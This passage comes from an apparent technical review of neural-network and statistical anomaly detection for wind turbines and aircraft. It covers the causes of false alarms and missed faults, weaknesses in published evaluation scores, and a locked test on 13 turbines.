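The filter could also hide real faults. On a farm with just over 20 turbines, only one or two can be above the 95th percentile for a given signal at any time. If three turbines developed the same fault at once, the filter would discard the warnings from at least one. The method also needs changing for live use. The preprint centres each average on the time being scored, so a 20-day average requires data from the following ten days. An operator would have to wait for those data or use only past readings,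 an approach the study does not test.

The paper describes software running on two wind farms, but the autoencoder results all come from one. On both farms, the software ran a set of statistical models instead of the autoencoder. At the first farm it also ran in a continuous mode, taking about 43 minutes to process a day's new data. That is fast enough for daily monitoring, but it doesn't show that the alarms are correct.

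### Hybrid networks

Some recent studies combine several types of network. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis and Remaining Lifetime Estimation*, Hes (2025) uses three in sequence, aiming to do without fault labels. An LSTM autoencoder detects anomalies and estimates when past failures happened, a convolutional network groups the anomalies into types of fault, and a Transformer predicts how long a component will last.

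The system's results on C-MAPSS, the simulated engine data, were competitive with those of related studies. Its predictions were less reliable on real turbine data from EDP. Hes attributes this to poor data quality, the small number of failures, and errors passed from one network to the next. For example, if the autoencoder misdates a past failure, the Transformer learns from the wrong date. Good results on simulated engines are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on turbines.

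Kang (2026), in *Trans GAN-WT*, reports much higher scores on about 498,000 readings from 12 turbines at a Chinese wind farm. The network combines a Transformer with adversarial training, in which two parts of a network are trained towards opposite goals. An encoder reads a window of 30 readings, W, and two decoders rebuild it as O<sub>1</sub> and O<sub>2</sub>. The software then feeds the first decoder's errors back into the encoder, so that a second pass, Ô<sub>2</sub>, concentrates on the readings that were hardest to rebuild. The decoders have different losses:

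L<sub>1</sub> = ε<sup>−n</sup> ‖O<sub>1</sub> − W‖ + (1 − ε<sup>−n</sup>) ‖Ô<sub>2</sub> − W‖

L<sub>2</sub> = ε<sup>−n</sup> ‖O<sub>2</sub> − W‖ − (1 − ε<sup>−n</sup>) ‖Ô<sub>2</sub> − W‖

Here, n is the number of training rounds so far, and ε is a constant close to 1. If ε is slightly above 1, both decoders at first learn mainly to rebuild the window. Later, training pushes the first decoder to reduce the error in the second pass and the second decoder to increase it. The aim is to make small deviations easier to detect.

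Kang compared the network with seven other methods. The network's F-score averaged about 96% over the 12 turbines, against 92% for TranAD, another Transformer, and 76% for an LSTM. TranAD did little better than chance on the bleed-air faults in *Pneuma*, so the anomalies in Kang's data are probably much easier to find.

They may also have little to do with developing faults. The network's inputs include wind speed, wind direction, power and rotor speed, but no component temperatures. So it can detect a turbine that produces too little power for the wind, but it would miss a bearing that runs hot without affecting the output. Kang gives no lead times.

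The error rates are also hard to interpret. Kang defines a true positive as a normal reading that the network classifies as normal, but the results are plausible only if abnormal readings are the positives. Even then, they are inconsistent. For the first turbine, the new network's precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that about one reading in 150 was abnormal, while the same figures for another method, support vector regression, imply about one in 50. Kang averaged the results over seven runs with different splits of the data, which may explain part of the difference.

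### Faults with and without useful warning

Operators commonly want at least two days' notice of a failure to give them time to choose a repair team and get spare parts, according to *Data Requirements and Prediction Scaling* (2024). The criticality counter adds a delay of at least 12 hours, so a detector would have to start flagging readings at least two and a half days before the failure, or about four and a half days before if it flagged only 60% of them.

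Faults that heat a component over weeks or months are the best candidates for detection. For two of the three generator failures plotted in the Brussels study, the warning would easily have met the two-day requirement if the operator had acted on the higher temperatures, but for the third it might not have. The warning for gearbox bearings was weaker, and the study does not report how early it came. Hes's review of earlier work is more optimistic. Most of the single-component studies it covers found signs at least two months before a fault became critical. But published examples tend to be successes, so two months is probably not typical of all faults.

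Faults that develop within hours are poor candidates for detection because the counter is too slow. Faults that appear only during start-ups and emergency stops are also poor candidates. Echeverria Delgado (2026) points out in *Decoding Transients*, a conference talk on using a Transformer for early fault detection, that ten-minute averages smooth out the rapid changes in these events.

A crack in a blade won't change the gearbox or generator temperatures unless it also affects how the turbine runs. Operators can install vibration, strain or acoustic sensors to detect such faults, but Hes notes that these are expensive and hard to use accurately in harsh conditions. Broken sensors are a separate problem, which *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction* (2026) tries to solve with a masked autoencoder.

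### Use by operators

Wind-farm operators can already use this kind of detector. The German trade-magazine article *Fehler im Betrieb von Windenergieanlagen erkennen* (Rehwald, 2026) presents Energy Fault Detector as free software for operators and service companies. Operators can set limits on the criticality counter and display the result as a traffic light.

The software also helps engineers to find the cause of an alarm. In an ordinary autoencoder, one wrong reading can produce errors in all the rebuilt values, so the largest error doesn't necessarily belong to the faulty part. A method called ARCANA searches for a correction, b, that would make the readings look normal:

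x = x<sub>normal</sub> + b

The autoencoder can reconstruct x<sub>normal</sub> well, and the largest values in b indicate which sensors best explain the anomaly. If most of b comes from one bearing's temperature reading, a technician knows where to look first, although the fault could still be in the sensor rather than the bearing.

Rehwald, who manages the software at Fraunhofer IEE, expects earlier warnings, less downtime and lower costs, but gives no results from a working wind farm. Most monitoring systems in the energy sector are proprietary, which makes them hard to compare. Operators may therefore know more about live performance than the published studies show. Liu and colleagues tested their system only on past data. They write that the test does not show how quickly alarms would reach analysts, what the analysts would do about them or whether the operator would save money.

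## What causes the false alarms and the missed faults?

Most of the false alarms in these studies come from healthy machines doing something that was rare or absent in the training data. Most of the missed faults either barely showed in the data or resembled something the network had learned to treat as normal. Some causes produce both kinds of error. For example, a broken sensor can make a healthy bearing look too hot or an overheating one look fine.

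### Rare but harmless operation

Uncommon types of aircraft can trigger many alarms. In *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems*, the software flagged 9.5% of the flight tracks at Las Vegas airport in January 2018, which is roughly 1,900 tracks given the airport's 20,000 or so arrivals a month. Helicopters accounted for 42% of the flagged tracks. Training a separate network for helicopters would probably remove many of these alarms, but each network would then have fewer flights to learn from.

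Some rare manoeuvres are good practice. In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away for another attempt, which is the right response to an unstable approach. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) reports 61 go-arounds in a sample of 20,000 airline flights, or about one in 330. A safety analyst may still want to know why the approach went wrong, but an alarm raised for the go-around itself is a false alarm.

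The closest equivalent on a turbine is a power restriction, often ordered by the grid operator. The turbine then produces less power than the wind would allow, as a faulty turbine might. The alarm counter of Gück and colleagues pauses during restrictions, which avoids these false alarms, but a fault that develops during a long restriction can't trigger an alarm until the restriction ends.

### Winter and icing

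Ice on the blades reduces a turbine's output, and some turbines limit their own power in severe cold. In *Architecture-Level Fusion of SCADA and ERA5 Reanalysis Data*, a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa in Finland, Rahman (2026) tested whether weather data could help a convolutional network tell these cold-weather effects from faults. The turbine data came from *CARE to Compare*, and the weather data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

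One version of the network received the turbine and weather data as a single set of inputs. Another processed them in separate branches, with a single learned weight for the weather branch. The table shows the results for December to February. The last two columns are derived from the precision and recall.

| Inputs | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 faulty samples | False alarms, per 100 faulty samples |
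|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine data only | 65% | 95% | 5 | 52 |
| Weather added to the same inputs | 81% | 82% | 18 | 19 |
| Weather in a separate branch | 80% | 92% | 8 | 23 |

Adding weather data to the same inputs cut false alarms by about 63%, but the network missed more than three times as many faulty samples. The separate branch kept most of the reduction in false alarms, with a much smaller increase in missed faulty samples.

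It is less clear that the network learned to recognise icing. Gück and colleagues removed the two offshore farms' locations and shifted the dates by a random number of years to protect the operators, which makes it hard to match a turbine with the weather it experienced. The shift preserved the seasons, so the weather data may have helped partly by indicating the time of year.

### Repairs, updates and slow wear

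A repair can change what is normal for a machine. Letzgus (2020), in *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring*, examined 600 signals from 33 turbines over more than two years and found that a third of them, including more than half of the gearbox signals, changed behaviour at least once. In one case, technicians replaced a cooling fluid during scheduled maintenance, and a gearbox bearing ran clearly hotter from then on. A model trained on the earlier data could flag that bearing indefinitely. Buchberg and Nielsen list software updates, sensor recalibration and replacement parts among other causes of such changes.

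Retraining the model on data from after the change stops these alarms. But a fault can shift a signal in much the same way. On another turbine in Letzgus's study, a hydraulic fault made the oil temperature rise steadily, and a model retrained on those data would have treated the raised temperature as normal. Analysts could use maintenance records to tell the two cases apart, but Letzgus notes that they rarely have complete ones. On an aircraft, a retrained model may also need new approval.

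Letzgus developed software that finds such changes automatically. It divides a signal into segments with readings as alike as possible, and penalizes each extra segment to avoid splitting the signal at every small fluctuation. It correctly identified whether a signal contained a change for more than 90% of the signals. It could also remove the most severe 60% of the changes from training data with a precision above 96%. The software needs a completed record, so it helps to clean training data but doesn't prevent live false alarms. It also can't distinguish changes caused by repairs from those caused by faults.

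Slow wear is harder to detect than an abrupt change, and frequent retraining can hide it completely. Rain, hail and sand gradually erode the front edges of turbine blades. In an earlier study, Buchberg and Nielsen estimated the energy loss at 2.12% over three years in the worst case, or about 0.7% a year. If a model were retrained every year, only the latest 0.7% would be there to detect. Buchberg and Nielsen acknowledge that the losses researchers look for are often smaller than the models' errors.

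Comparing a turbine with an old baseline shows its total loss of performance, but the comparison also reflects every repair and update since. A 2025 study by Buchberg and Nielsen found that performance had declined in 24 of 35 turbines, not changed significantly in four and improved in seven. Eroded blades don't recover by themselves, so the improvements must have another cause, such as repairs, updates or errors in the method.

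### Broken sensors and missing values

In three flights flagged by their clustering method, Zhao and colleagues found odd values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. They suspected a faulty sensor or a recording problem. Either can cause a false alarm, because the recorded data are abnormal even if the flight was normal.

A sensor can read too high or low by a fixed amount, drift slowly, exaggerate every change, become noisy or stick at one value. In *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026) show how one such sensor can distort the anomaly scores of other sensors. On one turbine, the gearbox oil temperature sensor suddenly began to read too high. Hot oil normally means hot bearings, so the network predicted a higher bearing temperature, and the healthy bearing seemed too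 cool. Real overheating could have gone unnoticed. On another turbine, a bearing sensor that read too low made a neighbouring bearing seem too hot.

Operators often don't notice a broken sensor right away, and they usually replace it only at the next scheduled maintenance. Some of the errors in the study lasted several years, so waiting for repeated flags would not have filtered them out.

Missing values cause a similar problem when the database stores them as zeros, as it did for two of the farms in *CARE to Compare*. A gearbox temperature of 0 °C under full load looks like a severe anomaly, but if the training data contain many such zeros, the network may learn to treat them as normal. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) deals with this by dropping every signal that is zero more than 80% of the time. A signal that is zero 75% of the time still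 stays in, and the detector loses any evidence of faults in the signals that were dropped.

### The masked autoencoder

Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen designed an autoencoder that can ignore a broken sensor without retraining. Each reading x<sub>j</sub> comes with a mask value m<sub>j</sub>, which is 1 if the network should use the reading and 0 if it should not. The software sets masked readings to zero and gives the network both lists:

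input = (x ⊙ m, m)

The mask lets the network distinguish a true zero from a missing reading. During training, the software masks half of the readings at random, so the network learns to work with whichever sensors remain. The loss counts only the readings that the network could see, with y as its output:

Loss = ‖(y − x) ⊙ m‖²

The network for the first wind farm has 68 inputs for 34 signals. It expands these inputs to 249 values, then compresses them to a code of 24 values. The researchers trained 200 versions on random resamples of the data. They flag a temperature when at least 97.5% of the versions predict a lower value than the measured one. This rule accounts for the networks' uncertainty but sets no minimum difference, so it can flag a temperature only a fraction of a degree above the predictions if nearly all the versions agree.

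The data cover 136 turbines on four offshore farms, about 1,000 turbine-years. The first test used 12 real sensor errors. If masking works, the scores of the healthy sensors should look the same during the error as before and after it. For most components, a statistical test found no significant difference, although this doesn't prove that there was none. In the two plotted examples, masking clearly removed the distortion. The results were weakest at a farm where all the gearbox signals were missing for more than two years.

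The second test used 22 failures that had led to the replacement of a gearbox or generator. The researchers compared how often the detector flagged a temperature in the 90 days before the failure with how often it did so in the first 30 days of the same operating period:

R = share flagged before failure / share flagged when healthy

Each failure's score was the highest ratio among the component's signals. A ratio above 2 counted as a strong detection, one between 1.25 and 2 as a marginal detection, and anything lower as a miss.

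| Failed component | Strong | Marginal | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Generator | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 2 | 22 |

Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen report this as a 91% detection rate, but an operator shouldn't expect the same from live alarms. A component may have a dozen or more temperature signals, so the highest of their ratios could exceed 1.25 by chance. The researchers didn't calculate the ratio for turbines that stayed healthy, which would have shown how often that happens. They also give no false-alarm rate. They argue that unexplained temperature rises are real and so shouldn't count as false positives, but an operator would still have to investigate them. They didn't run an ordinary autoencoder on the same failures, so we can't tell how many detections depended on masking.

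Masking also requires someone to know which sensor is broken. The researchers ran the network without masks, looked for suspicious errors and compiled a list of faulty sensors with the operators. Impossible values are easy to recognise, but readings from a slowly drifting temperature sensor look much like those from a component that is wearing out. If an engineer masks a sensor that is correctly measuring a hot bearing, the detector loses its most direct evidence of the fault.

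### Faults with little trace in the data

Some faults are too brief to show clearly in ten-minute averages. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, studied sensor and actuator faults lasting 10 to 50 seconds on a simulated wind farm. The largest blade-angle offset they allow, 3 degrees, shifts a ten-minute average by only 0.25 degrees if it lasts 50 seconds. Their detector is based on equations for the turbine's physics instead of a neural network, and it uses simulated data recorded every tenth of a second, which gives 6,000 readings for every ten-minute average.

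Averaging can also create anomalies. If a turbine runs at full power for five minutes and then stops for five, the ten-minute average shows half power in a strong wind, a state the turbine was never in. Buchberg and Nielsen warn that such averages can obscure the signs of a fault. But longer averages suit slow faults. Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen average their data over an hour to reduce noise, because the wear they look for develops over days to months.

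Other faults last long enough, but no sensor measures them directly. The 13 generator failures in the masked-autoencoder study were short circuits, which the temperature sensors could register only indirectly, as warming in parts of the generator. Both missed failures were short circuits. No threshold or network design can recover information that the sensors didn't record, so the remedy is another sensor, which costs money to install and maintain.

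### Faulty data in the training set

Detectors also miss faults that were present in their training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies that found autoencoders easily learn to reconstruct any anomalies they are trained on. At one farm in the masked-autoencoder study, many turbines had generator bearings that slipped, which caused sudden spikes in temperature. The slipping was so widespread that much of the affected data stayed in the "healthy" data. The average error for that farm's generators was about 1.5 °C, compared with less than 1 °C in most other cases, and the researchers think the slipping may be part of the reason.

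Even a long exclusion period before each known failure may be too short. The period in the same study was 90 days, but one generator's anomalies rose gradually from about 18 months before it failed, so about 15 months of its decline would count as healthy.

A stricter filter reduces this risk. *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering* (2026) compares automatic filters with experts who remove abnormal data by eye, on data from three turbines at an offshore farm. In most cases the automatic filters were more accurate and found subtle outliers as well as obvious ones. But a strict filter may also remove data from healthy operation in rare conditions, and the detector may then raise false alarms when those conditions return.

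### Anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds too well

Even with perfectly clean training data, an autoencoder may rebuild a fault. Bouman and Heskes prove this for the simplest type, which has no nonlinear functions. With readings centred on their average, such a network rebuilds a row of readings x as

x̂ = xVV<sup>T</sup>

where the columns of V are the few directions in which healthy data vary most. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so V<sup>T</sup>V is the identity matrix, I. Now take any anomaly that lies along those directions, a = cV<sup>T</sup>:

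â = cV<sup>T</sup>VV<sup>T</sup> = cV<sup>T</sup> = a

The reconstruction error is zero however large c is, so the anomaly can be arbitrarily far from every healthy reading.

Suppose two bearings normally have the same temperature, between 40 and 70 °C. The network can then represent both with one number, their average. If one bearing reads 60 °C and the other 70 °C, the network rebuilds both as 65 °C, and the mean squared error of 25 reveals the mild disagreement. If a cooling failure heats both to 120 °C, the network rebuilds both temperatures exactly, so the error is zero and it misses the dangerous overheating. An ordinary limit on either temperature would catch the overheating, which is a good reason to keep such limits alongside a network.

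Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in nonlinear autoencoders, even those with very short codes. They note that one proposed remedy, adding a memory of healthy examples to the network, makes it much worse at rebuilding normal data. Their experiments used images and tables of numbers, not flight or turbine records, so they don't show how many real faults this behaviour has hidden.

### Higher thresholds and longer waits

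The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the detector then misses weaker faults. Martín Gómez and colleagues deliberately gave priority to avoiding false alarms. They set the threshold from the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the scores on healthy data, with a formula that limits the false-alarm probability, α, for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation:

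threshold = μ + σ √((1 − α) / α)

For a probability of 0.001, the threshold is about 32 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 3.1 would be enough. The formula is safer because it doesn't rely on that assumption, but it makes the detector much less sensitive. In the scenario reported in detail, the false-alarm rate was about 0.08%, and the detector missed three of the nine faults.

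Waiting for repeated flags filters out brief disturbances, but it delays the alarm and may miss short faults. Comparing a turbine with its neighbours, as the Brussels filter does, reduces the effects of weather but can hide a fault that several turbines share.

### Aircraft and turbines compared

Detectors in both sectors have trouble with healthy but unusual operating conditions, faulty sensors, and machines that behave differently after maintenance. Harmless variation comes mainly from the crew, route and airport in flight data, and from the wind, temperature and control mode in turbine data. Flights have fixed phases, so analysts can compare one climb with another. For turbines, analysts can compare neighbouring machines, which isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

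Averaging can hide brief symptoms in both turbine and aircraft data. Turbine records contain averaged readings, while an aircraft detector may average its errors over a whole flight, as with the valve faults in *Pneuma*.

Researchers could measure these causes separately by adding known disturbances to healthy data. *DAE* (2021), a study of air-traffic data, adds gradual drifts in altitude or speed and constant position errors to recorded flights. It also includes ordinary flights from outside Europe to check how well a network trained only on European flights handles unfamiliar but normal traffic. A similar test for turbines could add sensor drift, a block of zeros or a simulated repair to a healthy record.

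A late alarm is also more serious on an aircraft than on a wind turbine. If an airline waits for five abnormal flights in a row before inspecting a valve, the aircraft carries passengers on all five.

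## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Many published scores probably overstate how well a detector would do in service. Critics of time-series anomaly detection research blame easy test data, generous scoring rules, and tests in which researchers had already seen the answers. Several of the aircraft and turbine studies have the same weaknesses. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published a turbine test that avoids most of these weaknesses, and their chosen method found only 5 of 18 faults.

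### Easy and unrealistic test data

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the public data sets that most researchers were using, from Yahoo, NASA and others. They called a problem trivial if one line of basic code could solve it. A typical line flags any reading that jumps too far from the previous one:

|x<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t−1</sub>| > u m<sub>t</sub> + c s<sub>t</sub> + b

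Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps within a moving window, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. Lines of this kind solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%. Wu and Keogh picked the constants for each series by trying many values against the labels, so their one-liners are not usable as detectors in practice. But they show that the anomalies were easy to separate from the rest of the data, so finding them is little evidence of a neural network's ability.

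Some of the aircraft tests have this flaw, such as those on engine vibration above a fixed limit and on take-offs with a drop in airspeed.

Wu and Keogh also found unrealistic amounts of anomalous data. In a few of NASA's spacecraft series, a single anomaly takes up more than half of the test data. Some labels contradict each other, such as those in a Yahoo series that mark one part of a flat line as anomalous and the rest as normal. In other series the anomalies come mostly at the end, which favours any detector that flags the last readings. The simulated engines in C-MAPSS are an extreme case, because with the labels some researchers use, a program could get a perfect score by flagging the last 40% of every record without using any sensor data.

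Wu and Keogh's remedy was a new archive of 250 series, each with exactly one anomaly. A detector's score is the share of series in which it picks the right location. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), whose paper *The Elephant in the Room* introduces a larger benchmark called TSB-AD, object that real records usually contain several anomalies. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the turbine test.) They add that many of the archive's anomalies are artificial, and that labelling only the most prominent one in each series leaves others marked as normal.

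### Private data and the best of several attempts

Gück and colleagues list five turbine studies, recent at the time, that used data outsiders can't obtain, and note that many papers present only a couple of successful cases. Wu and Keogh warn that private data can hide deliberate or unconscious cherry-picking. This is awkward for aviation because some of the most realistic evidence, such as the compressor and engine studies by All Nippon Airways and Rolls-Royce, comes from company records.

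Researchers can also report only their best result. A network starts from random weights, so each training run gives a different score. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this selection can matter by using detectors with no skill, most of which output random scores. The table shows how often the best of several attempts reached at least 90% of the top score from six real detectors on Wu and Keogh's 250 series.

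| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F-score | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The affiliation F-score gives credit for flags that are merely close to an anomaly. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR cover all possible thresholds and tolerate small timing errors. VUS-ROC compares recall with the false-alarm rate, whereas VUS-PR compares it with precision. A random detector's precision stays near the base rate, typically about 0.3% in these series, so repeated attempts hardly improve it. Lyu therefore recommends measures based on precision and asks researchers to report how many runs they made.

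According to Lyu, researchers also commonly try many thresholds on the test data and report the highest F-score. An operator can't do this, because they don't yet know which machines will fail. Almesafri and colleagues chose their threshold on the same data they used for scoring, and Gück and colleagues did the same with their alarm limit of 72. The turbine autoencoder's CARE score of 0.66 may therefore be somewhat too high.

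### Point adjustment

Point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, can make even random flags look good. A detector that flags a single reading in an anomaly gets credit for every reading in it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the reasoning, which is that one flag is enough to make an operator examine the period and find the whole anomaly. But the detector gets full credit even if it flagged that reading by chance.

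Suppose a turbine record has 1,000 readings, about a week's worth, and a fault affects the last 100. A program that ignores the sensors and flags each reading with a probability of 5% will flag, on average, 5 of the faulty readings and 45 of the 900 healthy ones.

| Scoring | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 45 | 95 | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
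| Point-adjusted | 100 | 45 | 0 | 69% | 100% | 0.82 |

The flags are identical in both rows. The adjusted score depends only on whether at least one of them falls within the fault. If the program flags a share p of all readings and the fault lasts for L readings, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>

A program that flags 5% of readings at random has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one reading in a fault that lasts 100 readings. Longer faults are even easier to hit by chance. A turbine fault that develops over 20 days covers 2,880 readings, so a program that flags one reading in 500 at random has a 99.7% chance of hitting it.

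Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment. Without the adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, which is perhaps more worrying because it suggests that training had added little. When Liu and Paparrizos ranked random scores against 32 real detectors by adjusted F-score, the random scores came 26th, ahead of several of them.

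*Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* (Bhattacharya et al., 2024) reports that developers of large pre-trained time-series models were still using the rule.

Kim and colleagues proposed giving the credit only if the detector flags a minimum share of the anomaly. With a minimum of 20%, the random program in the example would usually get no credit, because it flags only about 5% of the fault. Another version gives credit only for a flag within the first few readings of the anomaly. This suits early warning better, since a flag in the last hour of a 20-day fault is of little use.

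The event scores of Almesafri and colleagues and the CARE score are both lenient because they can credit an alarm raised outside the event. The CARE score's alarm counter provides some protection, because random flags on 5% of readings would almost never bring the counter to 72.

### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a detector, or the people designing it, before the test. A common cause is splitting readings at random into training and test sets. If a quarter of the readings go into the test set, about 94% of them have a neighbour in the training set from ten minutes earlier or later. A classifier trained on part of a fault can then recognise the rest of it from nearly identical readings, so its score is little guide to how it would do on the next fault.

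Splitting by time removes these near-copies but can leave data from the same machine on both sides of the split, as it did with the aircraft in *Pneuma*. The best protection is to keep all the data from some machines out of development.

### A locked test on 13 turbines

Liu and colleagues did this with the 36 turbines in version 6 of *CARE to Compare*. Before running anything, they fixed a formula that scrambled each turbine's identity number and set aside about a third of the turbines at each farm. The formula did not use faults or scores, so nobody could pick easy turbines for the test.

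They compared 100 combinations of anomaly score and threshold on 58 cases from 23 turbines. Principal component analysis (PCA), which works like the simplest, linear type of autoencoder, had the highest CARE score. They then scored this choice once on 18 fault cases and 19 normal ones from the remaining 13 turbines.

For comparison, they ran several other methods on the same turbines, including an isolation forest with the settings Gück and colleagues had used.

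| Method | CARE score (95% interval) | Faults found, of 18 | Normal cases with a false alarm, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, chosen beforehand | 0.506 (0.378–0.632) | 5 | 4 |
| PCA, threshold set on its own training data | 0.420 (0.223–0.594) | 13 | 12 |
| Isolation forest, original settings | 0.252 (0.098–0.425) | 13 | 17 |
| Isolation forest, tuned on the 23 turbines | 0.542 (0.430–0.661) | 12 | 9 |
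| Isolation forest, threshold set on later healthy data | 0.502 (0.395–0.603) | 7 | 6 |
| Average of the three largest sensor deviations | 0.544 (0.423–0.659) | 7 | 4 |
| Temperature and power models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of PCA, sensor deviations, and temperature and power models | 0.447 (0–0.519) | 1 | 2 |

PCA scored 0.249 higher than the original isolation forest, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.466, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny or very large. The differences between PCA and the tuned alternatives are too uncertain to say which is better. For example, PCA could be anywhere from 0.188 worse to 0.080 better than the tuned isolation forest.

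The alarm counts are less encouraging than the scores. PCA raised an alarm in 28% of the fault cases and 21% of the normal ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The original isolation forest raised an alarm in 72% of the fault cases and 89% of the normal ones, so an operator would have learned nothing useful from its alarms. The tuned version did better, at 67% and 47%, but operators acting on its alarms would still have sent technicians to nearly half of the healthy turbines.

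PCA's results also varied between farms. It found none of the five faults at farm A, one of two at farm B and four of 11 at farm C, where it also raised all four false alarms. Liu and colleagues had used the same rule to set the threshold at each farm, so that PCA would flag about 0.5% of healthy readings if conditions stayed the same. In the normal cases, it flagged 0.1% at farm A, 1.3% at farm B and 19.4% at farm C.

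On the 23 development turbines, PCA had found 13 of 27 faults, or 48%, compared with 28% on the locked ones. The samples are small, but one would expect a drop after choosing the best of 100 combinations. Many papers report only results on development data.

Liu and colleagues report a median lead time of 18 days, but this covers only five events and is measured from the first flagged reading in each. An operator who waited for the counter to reach 72 would have had less warning, or none.

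The test has other limits. Thirteen turbines are too few to give narrow intervals, and dividing them differently might have changed the ranking. Each test turbine also had its own healthy history for PCA to learn from, so the results don't apply to a newly built turbine. Above all, Liu and colleagues did not test a neural network, so the results show how hard the task is for simple methods but not whether an autoencoder would do better.

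### What a score of 0.5 means

In the original benchmark, flipping a coin for every reading scored 0.5, almost the same as PCA in the locked test. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gück and colleagues scored the coin-flipping on all 95 cases with the earlier labels, and Liu and colleagues did not try it on their 13 turbines. Even so, a score of 0.5 does not prove that a detector is useful.

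The coin's score depends partly on the scoring rules. Coin-flipping flags half of all normal readings, so its accuracy is about 0.5. If the accuracy falls even slightly below 0.5, it becomes the final score, regardless of how many faults were detected. Coin-flipping can also trigger alarms, because the counter moves up and down at random and eventually reaches 72. This takes 72 × 73 = 5,256 readings on average, or about 36 days, on healthy and faulty turbines alike.

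PCA reached its score differently. It left 86.5% of the readings in normal cases unflagged, and because this accuracy measure counts twice, it alone contributed 0.346 of PCA's 0.506. The other three measures averaged only 0.27. A coin toss and a detector that flags few readings can therefore get the same score, though an operator would experience them very differently.

The equal mix of methods shows how high a detector that rarely raises alarms can score. It found only one of the 18 faults but still scored 0.447, of which 0.385 came from accuracy. If it had missed that fault too, it would have scored 0 under the rules, as the temperature and power models did. A wind-farm operator would learn more from the number of faults found and false alarms raised than from the CARE score.

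### Do newer networks do better?

Newer networks might find more faults than these simple methods. The best evidence on this comes from tests that run both on the same data.

TSB-AD, the benchmark by Liu and Paparrizos, has 1,070 series from 40 data sets and compares 40 methods. They tuned each method on one set of series and scored it with VUS-PR on another. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), which presents a new autoencoder, uses the same fixed split.

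On the benchmark's series from a single sensor, a version of PCA came first, and more than half of the top 12 methods were statistical. Networks did better on series from several sensors, which are closer to aircraft and turbine data. A convolutional network came first on these, PCA third, an LSTM fourth and a plain autoencoder sixth. Liu and Paparrizos conclude that simpler networks generally outperform more complex ones.

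The ranking may not hold for aircraft and turbines, because the data sets listed in *The Elephant in the Room* include spacecraft telemetry and a simulated engine disk but no airline flights or turbine SCADA data.

Newer networks can have a larger lead over simple methods. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a new network (unrelated to the turbine score), compares more than a dozen networks with four simple methods. It measures the chance that an anomalous reading gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows results for three common data sets, none of them from aircraft or turbines.

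| Data set | Best network | Best simple method | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalIt2 | 0.830 | 0.804 | 0.790 |
| NYC | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| GECCO | 0.974 | 0.804 | 0.711 |

The lead is small on the first data set and substantial on the other two. But a different network did best on each, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. TranAD and Anomaly Transformer, which also did poorly on bleed-air faults, did worse than PCA on all three data sets. The isolation forest scored exactly 0.500 every time, which suggests that it was not working properly. The scores also use a measure that Lyu found easy to inflate by reporting the best of several runs.

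On turbine data, the main comparison is still the one by Gück and colleagues. In the locked test, tuning alone raised the isolation forest's score from 0.252 to 0.542, which makes their autoencoder's lead over the isolation forest less impressive. The autoencoder's 0.66 is still higher than any score in the locked test, but it was measured on different cases and labels. Rahman used the same turbine collection more recently but compared only convolutional networks, using the ordinary F-score.

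Researchers could now run an autoencoder on the 13 locked turbines, but the results for those turbines are public and could influence its design. Liu and colleagues therefore call for a set of turbines that nobody has used before.

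## What does helicopter gearbox monitoring show about relying on such alarms?

Since the 1990s, helicopter operators have used automatic monitoring to help decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Most of these systems contain no neural network. They calculate a fixed set of indicators from gear and shaft vibration and raise an alarm when one passes a limit. They are still the closest precedent in service for neural-network anomaly detection, because engineers have had to decide what to do about their alarms.

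Two fatal Super Puma helicopter accidents show separate weaknesses in gearbox monitoring. Off Scotland in 2009, a gearbox broke up a week after a metal particle had correctly indicated a fault, because engineers misjudged the warning. In Norway in 2016, the same kind of gear broke without warning. A monitor cannot detect a fault that its sensors don't pick up, and a correct warning helps only if a rule requires someone to act on it.

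### Vibration and metal particles

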